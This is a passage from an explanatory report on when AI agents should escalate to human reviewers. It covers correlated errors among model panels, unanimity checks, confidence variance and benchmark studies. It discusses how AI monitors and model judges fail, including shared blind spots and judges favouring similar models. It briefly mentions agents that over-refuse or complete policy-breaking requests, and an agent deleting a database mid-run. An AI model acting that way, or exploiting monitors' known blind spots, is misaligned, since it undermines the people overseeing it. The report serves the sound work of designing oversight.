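There are two reasons to be less optimistic about agents' decisions. First, wrong answers can scatter only if there are several of them, and a yes/no question has just one, so $s$ is 1 and the protection disappears. Second, the formula assumes that shared errors come from a smooth spread of difficulty. With the panel's overall accuracy of 88.2% and correlation of 0.15, it predicts a floor of 0.2%, but the true figure is 2%. Two panels with the same accuracy and pairwise correlation can therefore differ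 ninefold in how often they are unanimously wrong. Hossain and colleagues also found that the pattern of shared errors matters, and they recommend first using trusted examples to choose a voting method.

### Confidence that barely varies

Factories have long had a rule for measurements that are too steady. A control chart plots a measurement over time, such as the average weight of a few bottles sampled each hour. It has a center line and limits three standard deviations above and below it. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC* calculates that if the process is stable and its measurements are normally distributed, about one point in 370 (0.27%) falls outside the limits by chance, causing a false alarm.

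Another rule flags fifteen points in a row within one standard deviation of the center. Ximera, a teaching site at Ohio State University, calls this pattern "hugging the center line". About 68% of points should lie that close, so the chance that any given fifteen all do is $0.683^{15}$, or about 0.3%. On a continuous chart, the first false alarm would come after roughly 960 points on average.

In a factory, this pattern usually means that something is wrong with the chart, not the bottles. SAS's *Interpreting Standard Tests for Special Causes* reports that Nelson, who described the rule in the 1980s, attributed the pattern to samples that mix sources with different averages. For example, every sample might contain one bottle from each of four filling machines that are set differently. The bottles within a sample then vary a lot, so the limits that the factory calculates from them are too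 wide, and the hourly averages barely move by comparison.

Steady confidence can also be a warning, because it may mean that an agent's confidence doesn't track the difficulty of its work. Suppose an agent is right on 98% of easy folders and 70% of hard ones, and sees equal numbers of each. If its confidence followed difficulty, it would move between those two figures, with a standard deviation of 14 points. If it instead reported 84% for every folder, it would be perfectly calibrated overall, because it is right 84% of the time. But under the earlier threshold of 75%, it should ask about every hard folder, and it would ask about none. A calibration check would miss this problem, but measuring how much the agent's confidence varies would reveal it.

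The factory rule needs changes before it will work here. It compares new points with old ones, so an agent whose confidence has always been flat would never trigger it. The company has to compare the spread with what the tasks should produce, not with the agent's own history. The rule also assumes that successive points are independent, but an agent working through a directory meets many similar folders in a row. Minitab's *Variables Control Charts* reports simulations in which a correlation of 0.4 between neighboring points produced so many false alarms that the chart became meaningless. Confidence scores that bunch just under 100% are also a problem, because charts of single measurements gave four to five times as many false alarms when the data were far from normal. Nelson advised treating these tests as practical rules for action and not relying on their exact probabilities.

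The biggest difference is that a factory tries to keep conditions constant, whereas an agent's tasks vary. A good agent should report steady confidence over fifteen easy folders. One remedy is to give the agent its folders in random order. If half are hard, the chance of fifteen easy ones in a row is about 1 in 33,000, so a run of easy folders no longer explains steady confidence. Random order also removes most of the correlation between neighboring folders. A company can also slip in a few folders that nobody could judge, such as ones with their contents missing, and see whether the agent's confidence drops.

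Even then, steady confidence does not prove a fault. Tasks that people find hard may be no harder for the model, and if so, its confidence should stay steady. The only way to find out is to check whether its answers are less accurate on those tasks.

### Expected and observed agreement

Unanimity has the same problem, because models should agree on easy cases. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) drew eight answers to each medical question from one small model. When all eight agreed, they were wrong 13.4% of the time on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and 79.0% of the time on a set written for experts. A unanimous vote was therefore fairly good evidence of a correct answer on MedQA but misleading on the expert set. Repeated samples from one model share more flaws than answers from a panel of different models would.

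A trigger therefore has to compare observed agreement with the agreement expected at that level of difficulty, rather than with one overall average. Suppose five models with no shared flaw each err on 1% of easy cases and 19% of hard ones, for an average of 10%. Applying that average to every case predicts unanimity 59% of the time, but the actual rate is 65% because the models agree so often on easy cases. For the earlier panel with the 2% flaw and no variation in difficulty, the average accuracy of 88.2% predicts 53% unanimity, but the actual rate is 60%. Harmless variation in difficulty and a dangerous shared flaw both raise unanimity six or seven points above the prediction, so a company looking only at averages couldn't tell them apart.

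Sorting the cases by difficulty separates the two. Suppose half the cases are easy and half are hard, as before, but a shared flaw now affects 4% of the hard ones. On easy cases the panel is unanimous 95% of the time, as expected, and those unanimous votes are almost never wrong. On hard cases each model is right 77.8% of the time, which predicts 28.5% unanimity, but the panel is unanimous 37.5% of the time. About 11% of those unanimous votes are wrong.

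The sorting must not depend on how often the models themselves succeed. If "hard" means that these models usually get the case wrong, every case with the shared flaw counts as extremely hard, so a unanimous wrong vote is expected and the excess agreement disappears. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined repeated samples from single models. In three of four sets of GPT-4.1 results on graduate science questions, the rate of wrong majorities predicted from average accuracy was at most 0.6%, while the true rate was between 42% and 60%. But when each question was given its own accuracy and its own common wrong answers, independent sampling reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement among wrong answers, and nearly all of it in five open-weight models. A shared flaw could still be the reason a particular wrong answer is common. A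 company therefore needs a measure of difficulty from outside the panel, such as the type of file or how long people take over similar cases.

It also needs checked answers in each band of difficulty. If people check 400 hard cases and all five models answer them, the company will know the models' average accuracy to within about 2.3 percentage points and expected agreement to within about four, which is enough to notice a nine-point excess in agreement. But those 400 cases would include about 150 unanimous votes, around 16 of them wrong, so the checkers would have found the flaw before anyone calculated an expected rate.

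The comparison is more useful once a company has a baseline. Measuring agreement requires no further checking, so the company can then watch for a jump, for example after an update to one of the models. A jump is only a reason to investigate, though, since the models may have improved.

### Random checks of unanimous cases

The simple alternative is for people to regularly check a random sample of unanimous cases. This requires no measure of difficulty and no assumption about independence. If 3.3% of unanimous votes are wrong, 100 random checks have a 97% chance of finding at least one error. At five minutes each, they take about eight hours, compared with 334 hours to review every split vote in the table. However, small samples can't rule out rare flaws. Finding no errors in 100 checks is still compatible with an error rate of 3%, and it takes about 300 checks without an error to lower that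 figure to 1%.

Random checks can also catch more errors with the same number of reviews. In the panel example, reviewing all 4,013 split votes catches about 84 errors. If the reviewers instead checked the 794 votes that split 3–2 and used the other 3,219 reviews on random unanimous cases, they would catch about 187. This assumes the flaw affects 2% of cases. If it affected fewer than one in 1,250, reviewing the 4–1 votes would catch more errors than reviewing random unanimous ones. A company can't know which is true without checking some unanimous votes.

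Finding one error can help people correct or prevent others. A reviewer who finds a folder of tax records among those marked abandoned can search for every other folder of that kind, and the company can change the instructions.

Wang and colleagues tested a way to choose which unanimous votes to check. After a unanimous vote, their system searched for evidence against the answer and asked the model again. The model changed 14.0% to 26.5% of its wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of its right ones. A changed answer is therefore a good reason to review a case, but most wrong answers didn't change, so this method can supplement random checks but not replace them. Their system also set its threshold using checked examples of unanimous votes specifically, because a threshold that works on average across all votes can be badly wrong for unanimous ones.

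All of this assumes the reviewer can recognize the mistake. Hiding the vote probably helps, because a reviewer who sees a 5–0 result may make up their mind before opening the folder. But a reviewer who doesn't know how long the company must keep tax records will still approve the same folders the models did.

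## Benchmark tests: disagreement between models as a trigger

Benchmarks with known answers let researchers measure how often real models make the same mistake and how often they disagree when one of them is wrong, both of which were assumptions in the panel example. With one or two models, disagreement usually exposes between 30% and 60% of the errors. Larger panels can expose more, but they probably also produce many more split votes.

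### Repeated samples from one model

The cheapest method is to ask one model the same question many times and record how many of its answers match the most common one. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed 265,000 answers collected by a class of graduate students, with 50 samples per question. The questions came from AIME and from GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option graduate science questions. Agreement correlated weakly with correctness, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59.

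On GPQA, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Its most common answer was wrong in 52% of all cases. A trigger that escalated every case below 80% agreement would have sent 23% of cases to a person and caught about 29% of the errors, which is hardly better than picking cases at random. The trigger would have done better on the smaller GPT-4.1-mini with a prompt to reason step by step, catching about 61% of the errors by escalating 41% of cases.

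These models date from 2025, and Ding suspects that a few of the GPQA answers are mislabelled. But a small check on newer Claude models found something similar. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of 48 questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. The mid-tier Sonnet 4.6 got 20% of its answers wrong at that level of agreement.

Repeating a question may not show whether a model is sure, because its answer can be consistent yet depend on how the question is presented. When Ding shuffled the answer options, GPT-4.1-mini kept the same majority answer across orders on only 35% of questions. A company that wants to know whether an agent is sure about a folder should probably reword the question or reorder the files, as well as asking more than once.

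### Votes across models

A second model can object where the first would only repeat itself. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, define coverage as the share of the more accurate model's errors that the other model exposes by disagreeing. For yes/no questions and two models with the same error rate $p$ and error correlation $\rho$, their formula reduces to

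$$\text{coverage} = (1-p)(1-\rho).$$

If errors are rare and the correlation between the models' errors is 0.4, the models disagree on about 60% of one model's errors and agree on the other 40%.

Gorbett and colleagues paired up 15 open-weight models and had them judge true and false claims from five datasets. They took each model's verdict both from its answer and from a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. Disagreement between probes exposed only 39% to 43% of the false claims that the better probe had accepted. The models' answers did worse than the probes. On three of the datasets, after the researchers adjusted for the models' tendency to say yes, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models in a pair accepted were false.

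With more models, at least one is more likely to dissent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The majority was right on 84.3% of them, but at least one model was right on 98.4%, so a rule that escalated every question with even one dissenting vote would have caught at least 90% of the majority's errors. It would presumably also have escalated many correct answers, since one model in 15 is often wrong on its own. The majority vote was no substitute for review. It scored below the best single model, which got 90.5%, because models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

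### Comparing reasons as well as conclusions

A vote count ignores why the models disagree. Two models may split over a folder because one misread its contents, or because they read it alike but weigh the risk differently. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, argue that people are most needed when models share an understanding of a case and still reach different conclusions, because a better model wouldn't settle the matter. They test this on content moderation, where the decision is whether to keep or remove a comment. The method has four steps:

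1. Five agents judge the comment separately. All run on the same model, but their instructions tell them to concentrate on harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law.
2. Each agent writes a justification and votes to keep or remove the comment.
3. An embedding model converts each justification into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The method then averages the similarity of all ten pairs.
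4. The conclusions count as the same if at least four of the five agents vote alike, and the justifications count as similar if their average similarity is at least 0.72.

The test data were 1,000 English comments from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which keeps every annotator's rating. Wawer and Chudziak chose the 0.72 threshold on 200 other comments. They measured human disagreement by the spread of the ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1. The comments fell into four states:

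| State | Justifications | Conclusions | Comments | Average human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergent agreement | Similar | Same | 41 | 0.59 |
| Divergent agreement | Different | Same | 197 | 0.34 |
| Convergent disagreement | Similar | Different | 127 | 0.81 |
| Divergent disagreement | Different | Different | 635 | 0.73 |

One comment in the convergent disagreement state accused an unnamed group of being out of touch and wrecking other people's work. The agents identified the same features in it, but those focused on harm and community norms voted to remove it, while those focused on free expression and the law voted to keep it. The human annotators were split too, with a disagreement of 0.82.

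The target for escalation was the quarter of comments on which annotators disagreed most. Wawer and Chudziak compared the four states with six other methods:

| Method | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Four states | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Classifier trained on 200 comments with human ratings | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Difference between justifications, ignoring votes | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Spread of meanings over ten samples | 0.67 | 0.51 |
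| Split among the five votes | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Agreement among ten samples from one agent | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| One agent's stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.47 |

AUROC is the chance that a method ranks a random target comment above a random non-target one, so guessing scores 0.5. F1 combines precision and recall, and escalating every comment would score 0.40. By that standard the ordinary vote count, at 0.50, is a poor trigger, and the four states are a moderate improvement.

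Wawer and Chudziak do not say which states count as escalated in the F1 score. Escalating both kinds of disagreement would send 762 comments to reviewers and could not give an F1 above 0.49, so they must have used a narrower rule. If only convergent disagreement counts, an F1 of 0.59 implies a precision of about 88% and a recall of about 44%. The result held with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and MiniMax M3 in place of GPT-5.4-Nano. But when all five agents had the same instructions, F1 fell to 0.50 and the advantage over simpler methods disappeared.

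The biggest limitation is that the target is disagreement among human annotators, not error. Annotators can disagree because a comment lacks context, and they can all agree on a wrong answer. Wawer and Chudziak acknowledge that their target is imperfect and that they have not tried the method with professional moderators.

The state table also shows that when the agents agreed, humans disagreed more if the agents' reasons were similar (0.59) than if they were different (0.34). This is awkward for the method, which treats convergent agreement as the natural candidate for automation. The evidence is weak because only 41 comments had similar reasons, but it fits the argument about witnesses, since agreement is more convincing when the sources reached it by different routes.

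### Disagreement between judges in BLINDSPOT

Wawer and Chudziak's method applies to single comments, whereas *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreement between models to decide which whole agent runs need human review. Its benchmark contains more than 2,500 simulated interactions, averaging 14.7 turns, in which a user either tries to get an agent to break a policy or asks for legitimate help. Each interaction needs a label, such as unsafe completion, correct refusal or over-refusal.

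Code does the first part of the labelling. It replays the interaction and checks which tools the agent used, what they changed and whether the policy allowed it. Language-model judges then answer narrow questions that the code could not settle, for example whether a refusal was justified. They must cite evidence and state their confidence. A person reviews the interaction if any of these holds:

- the judges reach materially different conclusions;
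- a judge's confidence is below a threshold;
- the code has established what happened but not whether the agent's refusal or completion was justified;
- a technical fault has an unclear bearing on the outcome;
- the evidence supports more than one reading.

The reviewer receives the disputed turns, the relevant policy, the state of the system before and after, and each judge's label and confidence. Those labels may sway the reviewer, as a visible 5–0 vote might.

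Asif and colleagues don't report the confidence threshold or the share of interactions that went to a person. The code and the judges together matched the final labels in 96% of cases, compared with 89% for the code alone and 86% for the judges alone. Human review is the only other step, so people presumably changed the labels in the remaining 4% of cases and must have reviewed at least that share.

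The 96% doesn't measure accuracy, however, because no person checked a label when the judges confidently agreed on it and the code raised no doubt. Any wrong label that got through this way became final, so the benchmark can't show how many errors its review rules miss. The review also happens after the interaction has ended, so the rules haven't been tested on the harder task of pausing a live agent.

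### How often models share a mistake

The rules in BLINDSPOT depend on judges making different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. HELM had 71 models answering 14,042 questions, and the other leaderboard had 349 models answering 12,032. For each pair of models, the researchers measured how often both chose the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong. The average was 60% on HELM, against 33% for random choice, and 42% on the other leaderboard, against 13%.

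Models from the same company or with the same architecture chose the same wrong option more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In one case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, though Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two. Comparing these rates with random choice overstates how much models have in common. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would choose the same one more often than chance.

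Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that two models give the same answer, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the probability that two independent models with the same accuracy would. A value of 0 means that the models agree no more often than their accuracy predicts. The team sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same band from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both test sets, and question difficulty explained little of the rise.

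The same team found that model judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model correct 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate (51% against 41% on the multiple-choice version). The pattern held across nine judges after the team controlled for accuracy. A company that uses one model to check another's work should therefore expect the checker to miss the errors it would have made itself.

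Newer models share errors as well. Hossain and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The three judges provide as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones, by the usual formula for correlated measurements, $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$. A unanimous vote of the team's ten weaker, open-weight judges provides as much evidence as about 3.5 independent ones.

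*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar discount, with nine judges worth only 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Some of the 51 could still have shown up as disagreements, because the judges may have given different wrong answers. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models answered yes/no questions about the features of 300 writing systems. All four gave the same wrong answer on 172 of 3,000 items (5.7%), so a disagreement trigger would not have flagged any of those items.

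The highest correlation between models' errors comes from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model over 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The 0.77 figure probably overstates the problem for other kinds of work, because even ideal forecasters all get it wrong when an unlikely event happens.

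### Mixing model families

Gorbett and colleagues found that building a panel from different companies' models did not consistently reduce shared errors. Pairing models across families lowered the average correlation between probe errors from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe and from 0.42 to 0.35 with another. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with the first type and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with the second. About half of these shared errors come from the models' individual error rates, which a change of family doesn't improve. For individual pairs, the share of false claims that both accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a company would learn much more by testing a particular pair on its own tasks than by looking at who made the models.

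In Hossain and colleagues' tests, frontier judges from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, almost the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. Pairing a frontier judge with a weaker open-weight one lowered the correlation to 0.07, but the improvement is smaller than it appears once false alarms are counted.

On average, the frontier judges were right 89% of the time and the open-weight ones 66%. Under Gorbett and colleagues' formula, these accuracies mean that two frontier judges would disagree on about 11% of cases, which would expose about 52% of one judge's errors. A frontier judge and an open-weight judge would disagree on about 35% of cases, which would expose about 57% of the frontier judge's errors. If the company acts on the frontier judge's answer, the share of disagreements where that answer is wrong falls from about 50% to 18%. Reviewers would check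 about three times as many cases to catch a few more errors, because most of the added disagreements are the weaker model's mistakes.

Mixing models can still make a majority vote more accurate, though not reliably. Hossain and colleagues found that a mixed panel of eleven was less accurate than GPT, Claude and Grok alone on the 400 pairs (91.5% against 93.3%) but more accurate on 300 pairs about safety (71.3% against 68.0%).

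### Agreement reached through discussion

In all of these tests, the models answered separately. Agents that work together often talk before they decide, which may make their agreement even weaker evidence that they are right. Wawer and Chudziak cite three earlier studies of this. Estornell and Liu (2024) found that when models share training data, debate can lead them toward misconceptions they share. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) found that debate between different models can lower performance because agents give in to one another, and that longer exchanges make this worse. Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) found that groups of models settled on an answer prematurely, within two rounds.

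A company should therefore record each agent's vote before any discussion. If five agents are split 3–2 at first but vote 5–0 after discussion, a trigger based only on the final vote will detect no disagreement. The number of agents who changed their vote could also be a process signal, although a change may mean that the discussion worked.

### Agreement itself as a trigger

Escalating split votes is worthwhile if reviewers have the time, but it misses a large share of errors, and the models most worth using seem to share the most mistakes. The natural next step, which none of these studies takes, would be to escalate some cases because the models agree and count what reviewers find. The system in *Unanimously Wrong*, described earlier, does act on unanimous votes, but it asks the model again and does not measure what a person would catch.

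In the closest test, Gorbett and colleagues tried to rank the claims that two models both accept, so that people could check the riskiest first. Their simplest score takes the less certain of the two models' probes and ranks the claims nearest its decision boundary highest. In the top 10% of claims, 23% were false, compared with 10% in a random sample. A detector trained on labelled shared errors did better than this score with one type of probe and worse with the other. On unfamiliar datasets, the detector lost much of its accuracy and sometimes ranked claims worse than chance.

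The second model added almost nothing to this ranking. The better probe's uncertainty alone worked slightly better than the combined score, although a company would need labelled examples to know which probe was better. So the useful signal was a single model's uncertainty, and agreement between the models only determined which claims were ranked. This is weak support for using agreement by itself as a trigger.

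Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. It gives both models each claim and its opposite, such as that a folder is safe to archive and that it is not. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, and a person can look at that folder. After the adjustment for saying yes too often, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the errors that pairs of models shared in their answers, depending on the dataset. It can't catch a shared mistake when each model answers the claim and its opposite consistently. For example, models that treat every untouched folder as abandoned would accept that the tax records are safe to archive and reject that they are unsafe, so they would pass the check.

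## Benchmark tests: uncertainty as a trigger

A single model's uncertainty can take less compute to measure than disagreement between models. In benchmark tests, it is better for choosing which finished work to check than for deciding when to interrupt a run. An agent's confidence at the end of a research task separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but its confidence halfway through is only slightly better than a guess. In some tests, counting the agent's steps works better than either confidence measure.

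### Four ways to measure uncertainty

The most direct measure of a model's uncertainty uses token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token before picking one. If a model must answer "archive" or "keep" about a folder and gives "archive" 62% and "keep" 35%, the company using the model can see that it is unsure. For longer answers, the company has to combine the probabilities, for example by averaging them over all tokens. But many companies that sell access to models don't release the probabilities. In a long answer, the probabilities also partly reflect the choice of words. A model can be unsure whether to write "Paris" or "The capital is Paris" without being unsure of the fact.

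Measuring the spread of meaning avoids that problem. The company asks the same question several times and groups the answers that mean the same thing, usually by having a language model check whether each answer implies the other. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the spread is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k.$$

Suppose a model describes a folder ten times, each time in different words. Six of the answers mean payroll records, three mean test data and one means a customer backup. The spread is then

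$$0.6 \times 0.74 + 0.3 \times 1.74 + 0.1 \times 3.32 \approx 1.3 \text{ bits}.$$

If all ten answers meant payroll records, the spread would be zero. A method that compared only the wording would count ten different answers and give 3.3 bits in both cases.

This measure requires generating ten answers instead of one, and it works less well for actions than for text. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that two different database queries may return the same result, and that the same command may have a different effect once the files have changed. Repeating a whole run can be impossible, because one run may change the conditions for the next, for example by deleting a file.

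The method that takes the least computation is to prompt the model to rate its confidence. This works with any model and adds about a line of output per step, but the ratings tend to be high, round numbers. The last method trains a second model on past cases that people have already checked, to predict when the first model will be wrong. It often uses the other measures as inputs.

None of these measures is best on every task. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared several on finished runs by agents that search the web to answer difficult questions. Confidence stated at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85, where guessing scores 0.5. It beat every token-probability measure in all 15 combinations of model and test. Variation in meaning across eight runs did better only on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. But stated confidence was the weakest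 method in Wawer and Chudziak's test on hateful comments, possibly because a research agent has gathered evidence by the time it answers, while moderation is often difficult because it requires judgment.

### How models decide to escalate

A company can also let the model decide for itself when to call a human. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how models do this by default. The models predicted whether a guest would keep a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a comment toxic, and which of two movies a user would prefer. (A fifth task, on moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, served as a side check.)

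Each prompt included a hint with an accuracy figure, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. After making its prediction, the model chose either to act on it or to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time, which is its implied threshold. The table compares it with the 75% from the earlier example, in which a mistake costs as much as four reviews. The last column turns the cost rule around and gives the cost of a mistake that would justify each model's behavior:

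| Model | Implied threshold | Difference from 75% | Cost of a mistake, in reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | −22 points | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | −19 points | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | +6 points | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | +10 points | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | +16 points | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | +17 points | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | over +25 points | none |
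| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | over +25 points | none |

A threshold over 100% comes from extending a fitted line, and means the model would escalate more than half of its cases even if the hint were always right. The prompts in this test gave no costs, so the table shows the models' tendencies, not mistakes in arithmetic. These tendencies differ widely, and neither a model's size nor its maker predicts them. A company that swapped GPT-5-nano for GPT-5-mini could see far fewer escalations without changing its instructions.

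Confidence doesn't explain the differences either. Without the hint, Mixtral 8x7B behaved as though it expected to be right 97% of the time, yet it was one of the two models most inclined to escalate. So better calibration alone would not fix a badly placed threshold. It is probably safer to have the model report its confidence and let ordinary code apply the company's threshold.

Stating the costs helped most when the model could also reason at length. Qwen3.5-9B made the cost-optimal choice in 62.0% of cases by default. This rose to 63.9% when it was told that a mistake cost four times as much as an escalation, and was 61.9% with extended reasoning but no stated costs. With both, it rose to 78.8%. GPT-5-mini went from 64.7% to 75.8% with the costs alone and 87.1% with both. The runs with extended reasoning used only 50 scenarios per condition, so these gains are approximate.

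Training worked even better, though on an easier problem. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that took the accuracy from the hint and computed the expected cost of acting. The model then chose correctly almost every time, including on the movie task, which was not in its training. But an agent normally doesn't know the accuracy that the hint supplied. The experiment shows that a small model can learn the cost rule, but it doesn't show that the model can learn how likely it is to be right.

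### Training a second model to predict errors

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, tried to estimate the chance that a language model's content moderation decision is right. Most of the team works at Zefr, which classifies online content for advertisers. In their system, a language model judges whether a post breaks a rule and can answer yes, no, "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition". A linear model then estimates the chance of a right answer from the answer's token probabilities, the language model's stated confidence and whether the answer was inconclusive. If the estimate is too low, a person reviews the post.

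The best result came from GPT-4o-mini on English text. The strongest simple method, which uses the gap between the probabilities of the two likeliest answers, escalated 331 of about 900 cases, while the trained predictor escalated 148. The published accuracy scores imply that about 117 of the 331 were real errors, compared with about 105 of the 148. The trained predictor therefore doubled precision from 35% to 71% while recall fell from 78% to 70%, which is a large improvement for anyone short of reviewers.

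The reported savings are much less convincing. Bachar and colleagues report that the predictor cut costs from \$132 to \$38, and that trusting the model every time would have cost \$127. But their cost formula charges for every missed mistake and subtracts the cost of every caught one, so it counts each caught mistake twice. They set the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of a mistake. If each mistake is counted once, the predictor's 148 reviews cost as much as about 95 mistakes and prevent 105. Compared with trusting the model every time, that saves the cost of about 10 of the 150 mistakes in the test set, or 7%. The simple method does far worse, because its reviews cost as much as 212 mistakes and prevent only 117.

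Reviews this expensive require a precision above 64% to break even. Errors may also be rarer in ordinary use than in the test set, where the researchers chose an error rate of about one case in six.

The results were mixed on 1,500 videos in 12 languages. Even by the study's generous accounting, escalation with the trained predictor cost more than always trusting the model for two of the nine models, and at least as much as the simple method for three. The video predictors had about 800 training examples, compared with about 3,500 for text, which may partly explain the difference.

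The company can use the two inconclusive answers to identify what kind of help it needs. Bachar and colleagues suggest sending a case with unclear evidence to a senior reviewer, whereas an unclear definition may mean the moderation policy needs to change.

### Why step confidence says little about the whole run

A trigger for agents has to estimate whether the whole run will succeed, and calibrated confidence at each step isn't enough for that. Lin and colleagues give the example of a two-step run in which both steps succeed only if a single coin toss lands heads. An agent that reports 50% confidence at each step is perfectly calibrated, but multiplying the two figures gives a 25% chance of success when the true chance is 50%. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, the agent can report the same calibrated 50% at each step, yet the run can never succeed. The two cases differ only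 in how the steps depend on each other, which the step figures don't capture.

Small errors in step confidence also build up over a long run. If an agent has a 98% chance of getting each of 50 independent steps right, it has a 36% chance of getting them all right. If it reports 99% confidence in each step instead of 98%, multiplying the reported figures gives 61%.

Overconfidence and dependence between steps can cause errors in opposite directions. Overconfidence dominated when Lin and colleagues had a model answer chains of four questions. The calibration error was 16 to 20 points per question but 36 to 53 points for the chain. Dependence mattered more in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. Its planner can measure the distance to the goal, and Lin and colleagues counted a step as correct if it didn't increase that distance. For one model, multiplying the average success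 rates of the first 20 steps gave a 49% chance of completing them without a mistake, but the true figure was 62%.

Researchers have proposed many ways to handle this. Some give more weight to critical steps, some model how an error at one stage spreads to the next, and one fits a simple model to features of the whole run. Lin and colleagues can't say which of these is best, because the published tests use incompatible methods. They ran their own tests on simpler signals, asking the agent at every step for its chance of finishing the task successfully. The scores below are AUROCs over all steps:

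| Task and model | Stated chance of success | Product of step confidences | Number of steps so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia questions, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Household chores, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Household chores, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

On the household chores, counting steps predicted failure clearly better than asking the agent how likely it was to succeed. Successful runs finished early and failing ones continued toward the 50-step limit, so a run still going at step 40 was probably going to fail. Llama's estimates of its own success scored 0.29, which is worse than chance. They rose from a little over 60% in the first ten steps to over 80% in the last ten, when almost none of the remaining runs would succeed.

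The step count has limits too. It can't separate two runs that have both reached step 20, and it was useless on the Wikipedia questions with Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose runs were nearly all short. The agent's own confidence did better there.

Run length may also explain some good results for confidence. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, multiplied GPT-5.1's step confidences on ALFWorld and got AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.96, depending on the prompt. Replacing the confidences with random numbers gave 0.92 to 0.94. The product shrinks with each step because the numbers are below one, so it mostly measured run length. Tests of a confidence trigger should therefore start by comparing it with a step counter.

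### Warnings during a run

Confidence became useful only late in the web-research tests. Li and colleagues found that no measure had an average AUROC above 0.60 at the halfway point, and all were still below 0.70 at 90% of the way through. Stated confidence then jumped to 0.85 at the end. Using the lowest confidence so far raised the halfway score slightly, to 0.62, and combining five measures didn't help.

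The main reason seems to be that agents change direction. In one task, the agent had to find a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searched first for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for headmasters who had taught laureates, and found the answer only when it combined the two. Its early confidence of 65% to 70% was about a search it soon abandoned. On BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts, 87% of runs contained at least one such change, and the average was 8.5 per run. Confidence was almost unrelated to success before the last change, but the relationship strengthened over the five steps after it.

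Li and colleagues therefore recommend letting the agent finish and using its final confidence to decide whether to start again, which worked better in their experiments than intervening partway through. This makes sense for research, where a failed run wastes only time and money, but it can't prevent harm during the run, such as an agent deleting a database at step 12.

*TRACER* (2026), which combines signals from each step of a conversation between a user and a tool-using agent, reports much earlier warnings. With two Gemini 2.5 models, it typically crossed its failure threshold within the first 3.3% to 12.5% of the run, while other measures often took until 25% to 60%. Both findings may be right, since a confused conversation can show signs of trouble immediately, whereas a research agent is expected to start with poor leads. But an early alarm is useful only if successful runs don't also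 set it off, and the alarm's timing doesn't show whether they do.

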